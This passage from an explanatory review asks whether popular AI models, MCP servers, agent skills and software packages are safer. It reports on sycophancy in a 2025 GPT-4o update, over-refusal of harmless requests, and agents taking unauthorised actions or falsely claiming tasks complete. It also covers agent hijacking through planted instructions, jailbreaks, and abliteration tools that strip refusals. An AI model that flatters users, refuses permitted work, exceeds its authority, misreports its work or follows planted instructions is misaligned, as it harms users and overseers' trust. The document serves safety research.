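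Safety scores can also mislead. One model in *RSI Arena* had the lowest risk score on the FORTRESS test partly because it refused 22.8% of harmless requests. The untrained starting model scored well because it seldom gave coherent answers. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under several test conditions. The safest and least safe models kept similar ranks, while those in the middle moved around. One finance model's rank varied by nine places. A modest correlation between popularity and safety could therefore appear or disappear depending on the test.

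### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that did well with users, but withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI treated this as a safety problem because of the risks to mental health and of emotional over-reliance.

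User approval had influenced both the training of this update and the decision to release it. OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, which are scores that make highly rated answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

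Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small share of users and compared their thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those for the existing version. These results and most of the automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because users seemed to like it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

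The trial probably failed for the same reason as the training. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on their ratings learns to flatter, and a trial that uses similar ratings counts the flattery as an improvement. Adding more users would have made the result more precise but would not have corrected this error. Arena's votes have a similar weakness, because most voters judge an answer moments after reading it. OpenAI said, in a statement quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

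Even a slight preference for flattery among voters could affect a model's leaderboard rating more than the private testing described above. If flattery raised a model's share of votes against an equal rival from 50% to 55%, the model would gain about 35 rating points, compared with 22 from publishing the luckiest of 27 variants. New votes would not remove this gain, because the voters would be reporting their preferences honestly.

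Wide use also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could tell from monitoring early use, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. As the theory section suggested, a large number of users can reveal bad behaviour they can see. But by then millions of people could already use the model, and OpenAI needed a way to tell complaints about sycophancy from the general approval.

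This account comes from OpenAI, the company responsible, which called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. Still, OpenAI had little reason to falsely admit giving too little weight to its own testers' doubts. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

### The case for preference leaderboards

Arena can reasonably answer that it has never claimed to certify models as safe. It measures which answers people prefer, which may be what someone choosing a writing assistant wants to know. Its visitors ask their own questions, so companies can't prepare for it as easily as for a fixed test with public questions. It also publishes its ranking software and some of its data, which helped outside researchers find the problems described here. Nobody could audit Hugging Face's download counts in the same way.

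Arena has also corrected some of the biases it found. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it began counting votes from ordinary chats in May 2026, after finding that voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added terms to the Bradley-Terry calculation to remove both effects.

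The mistake is therefore mostly made by readers who treat a ranking of preferences as a ranking of safety. The computer scientists interviewed by Sadeghi and colleagues more sensibly used leaderboards to shorten a list of candidates, then tried the models themselves. Someone worried about safety would also need to run a safety evaluation when trying the models, because an hour of ordinary use can miss the same dangers that leaderboard votes miss.

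Arena now measures some of these dangers separately in its Alignment Index, launched in October 2026. The index uses records of real sessions to compare how often AI agents take unauthorised actions, attribute things falsely or deceptively present a task as complete. It is closer to what a cautious buyer needs than a preference rating is, but it covers only failures that Arena can detect in those sessions.

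## Population studies: are popular packages and agent tools more secure?

Researchers can test whether popular artifacts are safer by comparing a registry's popular items with all the rest. Most registry studies so far look for exploitable weaknesses and reveal much less about malicious code.

### A census of the MCP registry

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) recorded every server in the official MCP registry in August 2026. The registry was less than a year old and held 21,643 servers, with 72,606 published versions. Kraishan could get source code for 14,353, about two thirds. Most of the others had no usable GitHub address or linked to a project that no longer existed, and Kraishan left them out rather than assume they were safe.

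A program then searched up to 40 files from each project for 31 patterns, which Kraishan grouped into eight threat classes. A match doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit what was found, so Kraishan checked 294 of the warnings by hand, 42 from each class except tool poisoning, which produced none. The scanner's overall precision, the share of its warnings that were real, was 0.56.

| Threat class | What the program looks for | Servers flagged | Precision | Corrected share |
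|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated exposure | A server that accepts network connections without proper access checks | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Unpinned dependency | Installation of another package without a fixed version | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Unvalidated fetch | Requests to any web address that someone supplies | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | Outside text that reaches the command line | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
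| Ambient authority | Broader access than the tool needs | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Insecure secrets | Careless handling of passwords and keys | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
| Token passthrough | A user's credential forwarded to another service | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | Hidden instructions to the model in a tool's description | 0% | none to check | none |

The corrected share is the flagged share multiplied by the precision. The correction matters most for command injection, where about five in six warnings were false. The overall precision of 0.56 is somewhat low because Kraishan checked the same number of warnings from each class, and the most common class is one of the more reliable ones. Weighting each class by the number of servers flagged for it gives a precision of about 0.68.

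Kraishan rates exposure, command injection, token passthrough and tool poisoning as high-severity. The program found at least one of these problems in 11.1% of the scanned servers, or roughly 7.6% after correction. It seemed to miss few problems that a person reading the same files would notice, since only two of 120 files without warnings contained a real problem. But one person did all the labelling, so it is unclear how often a second expert would have agreed.

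### Stars and security findings

The rank correlation between a server's GitHub stars and its number of findings was effectively zero (0.008). A modest effect could still go undetected, because about half the servers have no stars and 85% have no findings, so most of them are tied.

Kraishan also sorted the servers by stars and divided them into ten equal groups. High-severity findings were least common in the most-starred group, at 7.5%, and most common in the second-lowest group, at 18.6%. But the 7,156 servers with no stars fill almost all of the bottom five groups, so servers in the second-lowest group are no more popular than those in the lowest, where the rate works out at about 11%. This makes it unlikely that, as Kraishan suggests, the second-lowest group has more findings because its servers are visible enough to attract users but not reviewers. The difference between these two groups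 must come from something else, perhaps many similar servers from one publisher that ended up in the same group.

A more useful comparison is between the most-starred tenth of servers, at 7.5%, and the rest, which average about 11.5%. Popularity seems to make some difference at the top.

Popular servers also tend to contain more code, so there are more places for both flaws and false warnings to occur. To separate the effects of popularity and code size, Kraishan fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the odds of a high-severity finding when the others stay the same. The model uses natural logarithms of stars, files and age. Each one-unit increase in log(1 + stars) multiplies the odds by 0.78, and each one-unit increase in log(1 + files) multiplies them by 1.94.

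For a server with 1,000 stars, log(1,001) is about 6.91, and 0.78^6.91 ≈ 0.18. Its odds of a high-severity finding are therefore 0.18 times those of an otherwise identical server with no stars. Going from 4 code files to 40 adds log(41/5) ≈ 2.10 units, which multiplies the odds by 1.94^2.10 ≈ 4.03. Together, the two effects multiply the odds by 0.18 × 4.03 ≈ 0.72, so the extra code cancels most of the benefit. The table shows the resulting chances if a server with no stars and four files had a 10% chance of a high-severity finding.

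| Stars | Code files | Odds relative to the first row | Chance of a high-severity finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.18 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 0.72 | 7% |
| 0 | 40 | 4.03 | 31% |

Stars thus help somewhat in choosing between two servers of the same size and age. They help only slightly in choosing between a large, popular server and a small, obscure one, because installing a server brings in all its code, including any flaws in features the user doesn't want.

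The benefit may be smaller still, because the 40-file limit makes large projects, which tend to be the popular ones, look safer than they are. If a project has 400 files, the program examined at most a tenth of them. Kraishan calls this limit conservative, which is true for the total number of flaws but not for the effect of popularity. The estimate for 1,000 stars also depends heavily on the curve shape the model assumes, since the median server has only one star.

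Other visible features were little better than stars as predictors. The regression found no reliable link with recent maintenance or a declared licence, and all the features together explained little of the variation (a pseudo-R² of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect fit). In a separate comparison, a server's connection method was much more informative than stars. Of the 308 servers that declared an outdated method called SSE, 44.2% had a high-severity finding, compared with 9.3% of those that ran only on the user's own computer.

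### Silent drift

Even if a study correctly links stars to security, its finding applies only to the versions that researchers scanned. Kraishan measured silent drift, which is a change in what an artifact does or where it connects while its name stays the same, by comparing successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Of these servers, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network addresses, and 40.6% had done so silently at least once.

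Much of this drift is probably harmless, since Kraishan counted every rewritten description as silent drift, and 36.4% of the servers had rewritten theirs. Redirections are more worrying. Kraishan found 370 servers (4.2%) that kept their names in the registry but sent users' requests to a different host. Most had probably moved to a new hosting company, but the user's software gives no notice of the change, and neither the user nor the registry can tell a move from a takeover.

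The registry also doesn't record the definitions of a server's tools. A publisher can change what a tool does without changing the registry entry, so the census probably understates how often servers change. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days.

Servers with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan attributes this to loosely managed projects, which both change often and contain more flaws. The comparison didn't adjust for code size or number of versions, so large, busy projects could produce the same pattern. Drift may still be a useful warning sign, because anyone can see it in the registry without reading code.

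Kraishan does not report whether popular servers drift less than others. Even if they do, their stars, like LiteLLM's downloads, reflect earlier versions. This is one reason to install a fixed version.

### Other scans of agent tools

One large scan also flagged skills from popular projects somewhat less often. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 31,132 skills for 14 risky patterns. They flagged 35.2% of the skills from projects with more than 100 stars and 46.1% of those from less popular projects. They took this difference as a sign that community scrutiny gives some protection.

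This comparison needs care. The rate for all 31,132 skills was 26.1%, lower than either figure, so the two figures probably come from a smaller sample in which the researchers deliberately included more skills with rare problems. The comparison also doesn't adjust for size, although skills of more than 500 lines had 2.14 times the odds of a problem. Adjusting for size could widen the gap or close it, depending on whether popular skills tend to be longer or shorter than others.

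*Context Matters* (2026) appears to find the opposite, reporting that a strict rule for combining warnings classed 50.8% of skill projects with more than 1,000 stars as malicious, and 61.4% of those with highly installed skills. But a project can contain many skills, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If a scanner wrongly flags 5% of harmless skills, and one flagged skill is enough to class a project as malicious, a harmless project with one skill has a 5% chance of being misclassified, while one with 20 has a 64% chance. The paper also concludes that combining warnings in this way can greatly overstate the problem. It found that many flagged skills no longer looked malicious when examined alongside the rest of the project.

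The choice of scanner can affect the results more than the choice of artifacts. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) used three analysis programs and found weaknesses in 86.0% of 222 MCP servers written in Python, while Kraishan's program flagged 15.2% of the servers it scanned. By contrast, *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) used a dataset of only 24 confirmed vulnerabilities. Counting flaws that a scanner suspects is very different from counting flaws that someone has confirmed and published, which is important for the older research on packages.

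### Reported vulnerabilities in PHP and Java packages

Popular packages look less secure than unpopular ones when researchers count published vulnerabilities. In *The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security*, Ruohonen and Ramadan examined 381,993 PHP packages, nearly all of those on the main PHP registry in December 2024. Only 777 (0.2%) had ever had a reported vulnerability. On average, those 777 had more installs, stars, dependents and forks (copies that other developers make) than the rest, and had published more versions.

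Ruohonen and Ramadan then tested how well these figures could identify the affected packages. They scored each method by balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on affected packages and its accuracy on unaffected ones. Guessing would score 0.5. Methods that used only the number of versions scored up to 0.79, and adding the popularity figures raised the best score to 0.84.

Popularity therefore added some information, but not enough to identify vulnerable packages in practice. A method that correctly classified 84% of packages with reported vulnerabilities and 84% of those without would flag about 650 affected packages, along with about 61,000 that had no reported vulnerability. The link with vulnerabilities also didn't run in the same direction for every popularity measure. In a regression that included all the measures, more installs went with slightly fewer vulnerabilities.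 The measures are closely related, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

The study replicated work on Java. Siavvas, Jankovic and colleagues (2018), in *Is Popularity an Indicator of Software Security?*, took the 20 most popular libraries from the Java registry Maven that their tools could analyse. They compared each library's downloads with the number of security warnings per thousand lines of code. More popular libraries did slightly worse, with a rank correlation of -0.17 between popularity and security, but chance could easily explain this (*p* = 0.45).

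The Java study's results support its cautious conclusion that popularity may not be a reliable indicator of security, but they can't show that the two are unrelated. With 20 libraries, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.45 in either direction to be statistically significant. All 20 were among the most popular on Maven, so the study compared very popular libraries with extremely popular ones. It also counted warnings about performance and multithreading as security warnings.

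The earlier paper *An Analysis of Maven Components* (Sajnani, Saini and colleagues, 2014) compared the quality of 2,406 Java components with how many of 55,191 open-source projects used them. It also found almost no relationship between popularity and quality, according to a summary by Siavvas and colleagues.

More recent Java research is consistent with the PHP result. In *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven*, Yang-Smith and Abdellatif (2025) compared historical records of 175 GitHub projects with and without reported vulnerabilities. A randomly chosen affected record had more stars than a randomly chosen unaffected one about 74% of the time. For the number of comments on bug reports and other issues, the figure was about 84%. They warn that larger projects naturally attract more discussion, whether or not they are less secure.

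### Why popular packages have more reports

One possible explanation is that attackers prefer widely used targets. A flaw in a popular package gives them more potential victims, which justifies much more effort to find one, and some of the flaws they find later become public. People have long explained the amount of Windows malware this way, though Ruohonen and Ramadan point out that the well-known security textbook they quote gives no data for the claim.

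Popular packages could also have more reported flaws because more well-meaning people inspect their code. According to Linus's law, all bugs are easy to find and fix when enough people look at the code. If that is right, a popular package may have fewer flaws left even though more have been reported. Researchers also often choose what to examine by popularity. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) ranked MCP projects by stars, collected 100 of them, and searched those for reported security problems, so an obscure server had little chance of being included.

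Popular packages may also have more flaws because they contain more code. The PHP study did not measure code size, and the number of versions is only a rough substitute.

The explanations are hard to separate using vulnerability reports alone. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) finds an average of 4.92 reported vulnerabilities per affected package in Composer, the PHP package system, and interprets this as repeated targeting of certain packages. But the same average could result from one careful audit of a large package, or from reviewers returning to a package after someone finds a first flaw.

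The number of reported vulnerabilities is therefore a poor measure of how insecure a package is. Suppose two packages each have ten flaws. Researchers study the popular one and find six, which its maintainers fix. Nobody examines the obscure one. The public record then shows six vulnerabilities for the popular package and none for the obscure one, although the popular one has four flaws left and the obscure one has ten. As Ruohonen and Ramadan note, few people would believe that the 381,216 PHP packages without a reported vulnerability are all free of security problems.

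Even an exact count of remaining flaws wouldn't show which package is safer, because attackers may search the popular one harder. If a popular package has four flaws, each with a 5% chance of being exploited in a year, it has about a 19% chance of a successful attack that year. An obscure package with ten flaws, each with a 1% chance of being exploited, has about a 10% chance of a successful attack.

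Popular packages look worse in studies that rely on published reports of flaws. The difference mostly disappears when a program scans everything, as in the MCP census, where the most popular servers do slightly better. Because a scanner reads obscure code as closely as popular code, this is what one would expect if popularity brings more code and more discovery of flaws, rather than worse programming. The comparison isn't conclusive, since the studies cover different kinds of software.

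The most popular projects may also have more resources for security. *A Demand-Side Viewpoint to Software* (2018), a study of WordPress plugins, cites earlier findings that popular websites are more likely to use basic security features. But better security may also make a project more popular. In *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025), Java package versions without a known vulnerability had about 340 more dependents on average than vulnerable versions of the same package, and the researchers infer that developers prefer the safer versions when they can. Developers can only make this choice after someone has found and published the vulnerability, so it offers little protection against flaws that nobody has noticed.

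Overall, the evidence supports giving popularity a little weight when choosing between similar tools, mainly when one of them is among the most popular. It doesn't support treating a tool with 200 stars as noticeably safer than one with 20.

### How well popular projects fix flaws

There is only weak evidence that popular projects fix flaws faster, which could make them safer even if they had as many flaws as others. Imtiaz, Khanom and Williams (2021), in *Open or Sneaky?*, studied 4,377 security advisories (public notices of vulnerabilities) from seven package registries. Developers of packages with more dependents released finished fixes slightly sooner (the correlation between number of dependents and delay was -0.10). Their security releases also changed slightly less code (-0.09), which makes the releases easier to adopt.

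However, packages with more dependents were no more likely to mention security fixes in their release notes, and public databases listed their vulnerabilities no sooner. In the PHP registry, packages with more dependents took slightly longer to publish their fixes. Imtiaz and colleagues concluded that choosing a popular package does not ensure good practice. They had to use dependent counts from September 2021 for fixes that were often years older, so some packages may have become popular only after their fixes came out.

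A later study, *Chasing the Clock* (Rabbi, Champa and colleagues, 2025), found that more popular Java libraries took slightly longer to remove vulnerabilities, with a correlation of 0.13 between popularity and the time to a fix. The paper's conclusion misstates this result as more popular libraries fixing vulnerabilities faster.

The two studies measured different delays. Rabbi and colleagues measured from when the first vulnerable version appeared, so their figures include the time before anyone knew about the flaw. The averages were around four years and depend largely on how long discovery took. If having more people look at the code meant flaws were found quickly, popular libraries should have had shorter delays. Larger and more complicated code may have cancelled this advantage, and the study didn't adjust for code size.

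### Malicious intent

None of these comparisons shows whether popular artifacts are less likely to contain deliberate malware. Tool poisoning was the only class in Kraishan's study aimed mainly at malice, and the patterns could detect only openly written instructions. They would probably have missed the line in postmark-mcp that copied every email to its publisher, because it looked like ordinary email code. Liu and colleagues counted malicious and careless skills together. When they manually reviewed the 87 highest-risk skills, they found clear signs of malice in 23.

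In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) distinguished malicious skills from potentially dangerous ones. They examined 6,309 skills and judged about one in twenty to be suspicious or malicious, while seven in ten could do something potentially dangerous, such as run commands or read credentials. They deliberately left out the most popular skills, reasoning that others already scrutinise them, so their data can't show whether that scrutiny works. They also hadn't finished checking how many of the skills they flagged as suspicious or malicious were flagged correctly.

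Confirmed malware is so rare that a fair comparison would need a very large sample. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) collected 98,380 skills, and Pandey and colleagues cite 157 confirmed malicious skills from that work, or 0.16%. At that rate, if popularity made no difference, the 1,000 most popular skills would contain one or two malicious ones on average, with about a 20% chance of containing none. Finding none would therefore be only weak evidence that popular skills are safer.

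Skills on ClawHub also get little human scrutiny. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that 77.9% of its 65,175 skills had neither a star nor a comment in June 2026. The most downloaded tenth received 46.9% of all downloads, so any careful readers are probably concentrated there too. ClawHub's three scanners can't easily make up for the lack of human review, since they disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills all three had checked. In the same study, two annotators reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The scanners flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills the annotators thought needed a closer look.

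Xiong and Zhang also tested whether downloads predicted which skills would still be on ClawHub three weeks later. This is an indirect measure of safety, because skills disappear for harmless reasons as well as for malware. Downloads did not reliably predict whether a skill remained, since the direction of the link reversed when the researchers looked only at skills created before late March.

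## Population studies: are popular models and fine-tunes safer?

Testing how safely a model behaves requires running it, asking it for things it should refuse and judging the answers. This takes longer than scanning a package's code, and the largest study of popular models did not include it. Other researchers have tested particular models this way, but they did not set out to compare popular models with obscure ones.

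### What distinguishes popular models on Hugging Face

In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared popular and unpopular models on 31 features, such as the length of the model card, the number of files and the presence of a licence. They began with all 2.67 million public models on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026, then removed any that were less than 180 days old, were smaller than 300 MiB or had fewer than two likes. The likes rule removed 93% of the models that had passed the other two, leaving 66,909. Even the study's unpopular models had therefore attracted some attention.

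Wu and colleagues counted models in the top 10% as popular and those in the bottom 80% as unpopular. They ran each comparison once with monthly downloads and once with total likes, because the rank correlation between the two is only moderate (0.36).

With this many models, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so the size of a difference matters more. When popularity was measured by downloads, the two groups differed significantly on 28 of the 31 features, but only 13 of these differences met the usual threshold for a small effect and none met the threshold for a medium one. When it was measured by likes, 29 differences were significant and 8 were at least small.

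The largest difference was in the length of the model cards. When models were ranked by downloads, the median card had 451 words for popular models and 234 for unpopular ones. A random popular card was longer than a random unpopular one about 65% of the time, an effect size of 0.296 (the chance that it is longer minus the chance that it is shorter). Popular cards also had more code examples and more links to GitHub and research papers.

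A program can often tell popular models from unpopular ones by combining small differences between them. Given one of each, the best program ranked the popular model higher about 86% of the time when popularity meant downloads and 85% when it meant likes.

A few models with enormous numbers of automated downloads could have distorted the results, so Wu and colleagues removed the most downloaded 1% (670 models) and repeated the analysis. Every feature that had at least a small effect still had one, and the programs became only slightly less accurate. The check does little to rule out distortion from automated downloads of less popular models, which stayed in the data.

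None of the 31 features measures how a model behaves. The feature most clearly related to safety is the use of SafeTensors, a file format that avoids the risk of running hidden code when a program loads a model but offers no other protection. Models with many downloads used it more often, but the effect size of 0.107 means the two groups differed by at most about 17 percentage points. The difference was negligible when models were grouped by likes.

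Wu and colleagues also read 18 popular model cards and found that 12 discussed intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. They did not read a matching set of cards for unpopular models, so this doesn't show that popular models come with more warnings. A good model card can help a careful user, but it is easy to copy. The fake Privacy Filter repository described earlier copied OpenAI's card almost word for word, so it would have scored well on most of these documentation features.

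### How a fine-tune loses its safety training

Developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned to write. Anyone who has the model's files can change this behaviour by fine-tuning, which adjusts the numbers in those files so that the model's answers match a new set of examples more closely. If the examples never include a refusal, the adjustments can weaken refusals without anyone noticing.

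Suppose a well-known company releases ExampleChat-8B and publishes good safety results for it. A stranger trains the model further on customer-service conversations and uploads it as ExampleChat-8B-Support. The name is accurate, since the model does come from ExampleChat. But the company ran its safety tests on the original, and the stranger may not have run any, so a buyer who trusts the name is relying on results for a different model.

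Qi and colleagues warned in 2023 that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even when nobody intends it to. Measurements from 2025 mostly concern models whose makers compromised safety deliberately. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models that lacked safeguards, 12 made by each of four methods, along with the models they came from. They asked each model 55 harmful questions and counted the answers that contained none of 227 typical refusal phrases.

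| How people made the model | Questions the original models answered | Questions the new models answered |
|---|---|---|
| Training on harmful data or data without refusals | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Abliteration | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% |

Abliteration edits a model's numbers directly to suppress the internal pattern that leads to refusals. Merging combines two or more models into one, and compression stores the numbers less precisely so the model fits on an ordinary computer. In the last two rows, most of the original models had already lost their safeguards, so the rates hardly changed.

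An answer without a refusal phrase could still be useless, so Lin and colleagues also had two AI models rate how harmful the answers were, from 1 to 5. For training and abliteration, the average rating rose from below 2 to above 4.

Merging models can hide where unsafe behaviour came from. Lin and colleagues describe Konstanta-7B, a merged model that answered 58% of the harmful questions. Its two parent models answered 85% and 47%, but neither appears in its name.

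*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found a similar gap with 50 different requests. Twenty modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of them on average, while five original models complied with 19.2%. Size made no consistent difference, and some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. The journal published a two-page correction in January 2026, so the exact figures are worth checking against it.

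One of Sokhansanj's five originals shows that a reputable developer can also release a fine-tune with weak refusals. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B complied with 39% of the requests, while none of the other four exceeded 18%. DeepSeek made it by training a version of Alibaba's Qwen, without the safety training Alibaba gives its chat models, on answers from DeepSeek's own, much larger R1. Qwen's own chat models were among the most cautious in the test, so a user who recognised the name could easily have expected similar caution from this model.

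More recently, in *RSI Arena*, some models trained by AI agents refused far fewer harmful requests than the model Nvidia built from the same starting point. None of these studies tested a random sample of ordinary fine-tunes, so they don't show how often a harmless fine-tune loses its refusals. Developers also have no reliable way to prevent such losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls technical protections for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, immature.

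### Models that are popular because they refuse less

Some people choose a model because someone has removed its safeguards. Uploaders often advertise such models as "uncensored" or "abliterated". WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, describes legitimate uses for them. Security researchers use them to study attacks, and police could use them to simulate terrorist plots. The report also describes a user of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked such a model about explosives.

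Removing a model's safeguards used to take expertise. Since late 2025, a free program called Heretic has done it automatically, in as little as a few minutes. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) estimates that the number of new uncensored models published each month rose from about 89 before Heretic's release to 338 afterwards. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told NPR that AI models are tools, so criminals will use them. He also objected to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable.

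Estimates of how many such models exist depend on what researchers count:

| Source | Data up to | What the source counts | Number | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 1 July 2025 | Text models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 | 15,461 per model on average |
| Sokhansanj | 9 September 2025 | Text models whose name, labels or description contain words such as "uncensored" | 8,608 | 43.1 million in total |
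| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Newly modified models and compressed copies | 3,471 and 8,164 | not counted |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Abliterated models only | over 6,000 | not given |

The average of 15,461 downloads per model greatly overstates the demand for models with their safeguards removed. Only 7.9% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads, and the ten most downloaded account for 85 million of the roughly 179 million total implied by that average. Seven of those ten are original releases of Mistral, GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, which people may have downloaded for reasons unrelated to refusals.

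Sokhansanj's total of 43.1 million downloads is more informative, though it lacks figures for about a tenth of the models, and his search terms included "roleplay", which can bring in models that still have their safeguards. The total is only slightly more than the 38.4 million downloads of a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so uncensored models are a small part of what people download from Hugging Face. On OpenRouter, a service through which programmers use models on other companies' computers, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529.

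Five accounts received 61% of the downloads Sokhansanj counted, and 20 received 86%. The busiest, mradermacher, mainly publishes compressed copies of other people's models and had over 9.2 million downloads. If an account publishes both safe models and models stripped of their safeguards, its popularity does little to help users tell them apart. 10a Labs found 364 compressed uncensored models from another converter, RichardErkhov, who had uploaded more than 26,000 models in all.

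Copies also divide a model's downloads across several pages. According to 10a Labs, people repackage each uncensored model 2.4 times on average, usually under a different account. If the original has 3,000 downloads and two copies have 4,000 each, the original's page shows just over a quarter of the total. Copies also remain available after a registry removes the original. 10a Labs used an AI model to classify the repositories and did not have people check the results, so its figures are approximate.

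A high download count for one of these models is no reason for someone who wants refusals to trust it, because the count shows that many people wanted a model without them. The danger is greater when the user doesn't know that refusals are missing. Lin and colleagues found that only 16.5% of the models they identified carried Hugging Face's "Not-For-All-Audiences" label. A rule that accepted any model with more than 10,000 downloads would have let through about 900 of the 11,598 models, including the ones that never had safeguards.

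Users can also get an uncensored model as part of another product. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that include, recommend or default to one. About 16% process documents, and few users of a document tool would think to ask whether its model refuses harmful requests. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious. One of these, a hacking tool, had 201 stars. In its search skill, Vercel tells agents to be sceptical below about 100 stars.

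All these counts leave out image generators, which Sokhansanj excluded because they follow different patterns. Image generators are usually smaller, so more people run them on their own computers and remove their safeguards, and people routinely use them to make pornographic images and fraudulent deepfakes.

### Safety tests of widely used open models

Most of the most downloaded models have not had their safety training removed, but some never had any. GPT-2 ranked first in Sayed and Schuldt's 30 September 2025 list of text-generation models, with 11.6 million downloads. OpenAI released it in 2019, before developers routinely trained models to refuse harmful requests. OPT-125M, in second place, also predates this practice. The other eight were newer models from Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI and Google.

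The US government has tested a few widely used models more closely. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. With the jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

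CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as those built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

CAISI reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Many people had evidently chosen models with weak resistance to misuse, though some may have wanted them for research or for tasks where that weakness didn't matter.

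This doesn't mean that less safe models were more popular in general. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it compared several models' Hugging Face downloads in the month after release. Kimi had 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss, so gpt-oss had more than twice as many as R1. The list from 30 September also includes the smaller gpt-oss model, with 6.6 million downloads, but no DeepSeek model.

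DeepSeek did better on a different measure of popularity, the number of queries on OpenRouter. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries there in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight model that CAISI used for comparison.

CAISI had reasons to emphasise the weaknesses of Chinese models. The government's AI plan directed it to study them, and the Commerce Secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But its later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model was probably more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models. The best of 31 publicly known attacks never succeeded against it, though attacks CAISI developed for each model did better.

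GLM-5.2's safety results also depended heavily on the test. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software, without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. A buyer could not have learned this from Z.ai, which had published no safeguard or agent-security results.

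The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint British and American test from July 2026, similarly found that another Chinese model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks.

| Model | Evidence of adoption | Result of safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Downloads of all DeepSeek models rose nearly 1,000% in 2025 | Responded to 94% of malicious requests with a jailbreak |
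| gpt-oss | More than twice R1's downloads in the first month | Part of the American group, but without a separate score in CAISI's summary |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | A tenth of R1's downloads in the first month | CAISI did not test its safeguards |
| GLM-5.2 | Not reported | Resisted known hijacking attacks but helped develop software attacks |
| Kimi K3 | Not reported | Attempted to develop software attacks |

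The table has too many gaps to show whether adoption and safety go together. The scores also come from different setups. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the open-weight models without extra filters, as many users would on their own computers, but left the American companies' filters on. This is a fair comparison of what users get, but not of the models alone. CAISI warned that anyone running GLM-5.2 themselves can remove its safeguards. Because CAISI tested the original files, its results don't apply to the fine-tunes that share GLM-5.2's name.

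### A study that would answer the question

None of these studies compares popularity with safety scores across many models. Sokhansanj came closest, with 25 models, but chose them to cover different families and sizes and compared their answers by family and size, not by downloads. With 25 models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.4 in either direction to be statistically significant. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 would require about 195 models, and a correlation of 0.1 would require about 780.

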